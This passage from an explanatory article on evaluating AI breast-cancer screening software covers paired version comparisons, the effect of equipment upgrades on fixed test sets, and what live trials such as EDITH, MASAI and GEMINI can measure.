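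The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version, 88.2% for the new one and 79.0% for the human readers. The human readers' specificity was far below what readers achieve in ordinary screening, partly because people who know a test contains many cancers tend to recall more cases, so the results are a poor guide to how the AI system would compare with radiologists in a clinic.

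They are much better evidence about the change of version, because both versions scored the same images. Cases on which the two agree cancel out. If they disagree on m of n cancers, and their sensitivity is about equal, the margin for the difference in sensitivity is roughly

1.96 × √m / n

If two versions of an AI were tested on the same 300 cancers and disagreed on 12, for example, the margin of error on the difference in their sensitivity would be 2.3 percentage points. If each version were tested on a separate group of 300 cancers, the margin would be 4.8 points at a sensitivity of 90%. Using cases with known diagnoses also lets researchers test an update without waiting for new cancers to develop.

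Larger archives can serve the same purpose. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial AI system on Norwegian screening examinations. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer one to 93.5%. The shares were almost identical for interval cancers (45.0% and 44.5%). The gain could reflect better ranking, or the newer version could be giving the highest score to more examinations overall. Either way, a company's update can change which women an AI system flags even if no centre changes its machines.

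A fixed test set can't detect the effects of later changes to imaging equipment. If Aberdeen had retested Mia on a fixed set of old images after its machines were upgraded, Mia would have given exactly the same scores as before, even though the flag rate in the clinic had tripled. Adding new cases each year helps, but only after centres have used the new software and doctors have confirmed the diagnoses.

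Stored for-processing images could partly solve this problem. A manufacturer could run its new image processing on the old exposures, and researchers could then compare an AI system's scores on both versions of each image before any centre installed the upgrade. The comparison would use known cancers to test both the threshold and the ranking. It would not cover changes in dose, beam or detector, because these affect the exposure itself.

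### What only a live trial can measure

A small fraction of EDITH's 660,000 women would be enough to find a threshold failure, but the trial has to be large because cancers are rare and because it measures what happens when radiologists and AI systems work together. A flag helps a woman only if radiologists decide to recall her, and arbitrators sometimes overrule flags on women who have cancer, as they did in Warren and colleagues' reader study. Readers may also become less careful when an AI system calls an examination low-risk, and a score check cannot measure either effect.

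It also cannot measure whether AI saves work or changes how many cancers appear between screens. Ciurescu and colleagues report that, in MASAI's final results, AI increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and reduced screen reading by 44%. Five studies that introduced AI without randomisation, including one of 463,094 women in Germany, found 22% more cancers on average (combined interval 8% to 37%). Although this interval is narrower, Ciurescu and colleagues give more weight to MASAI's randomised result because the groups in the other studies may have differed for reasons unrelated to AI.

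EDITH's use of clinic days protects it well against such differences. All three arms share a centre's machines, staff and software, so an upgrade during the trial should affect each arm's images about equally. The comparison between arms remains fair, although the result will average the AI system's performance before and after the upgrade.

Live use also exposes ordinary breakdowns, such as the session timeout in GEMINI, which affected 29.1% of eligible women according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. An evaluation of stored images would leave such women out from the start. EDITH will keep them in their assigned arm and give them ordinary double reading. If an AI system cannot read a tenth of a centre's examinations, as in GEMINI, EDITH's results will therefore reflect the reduced benefit.
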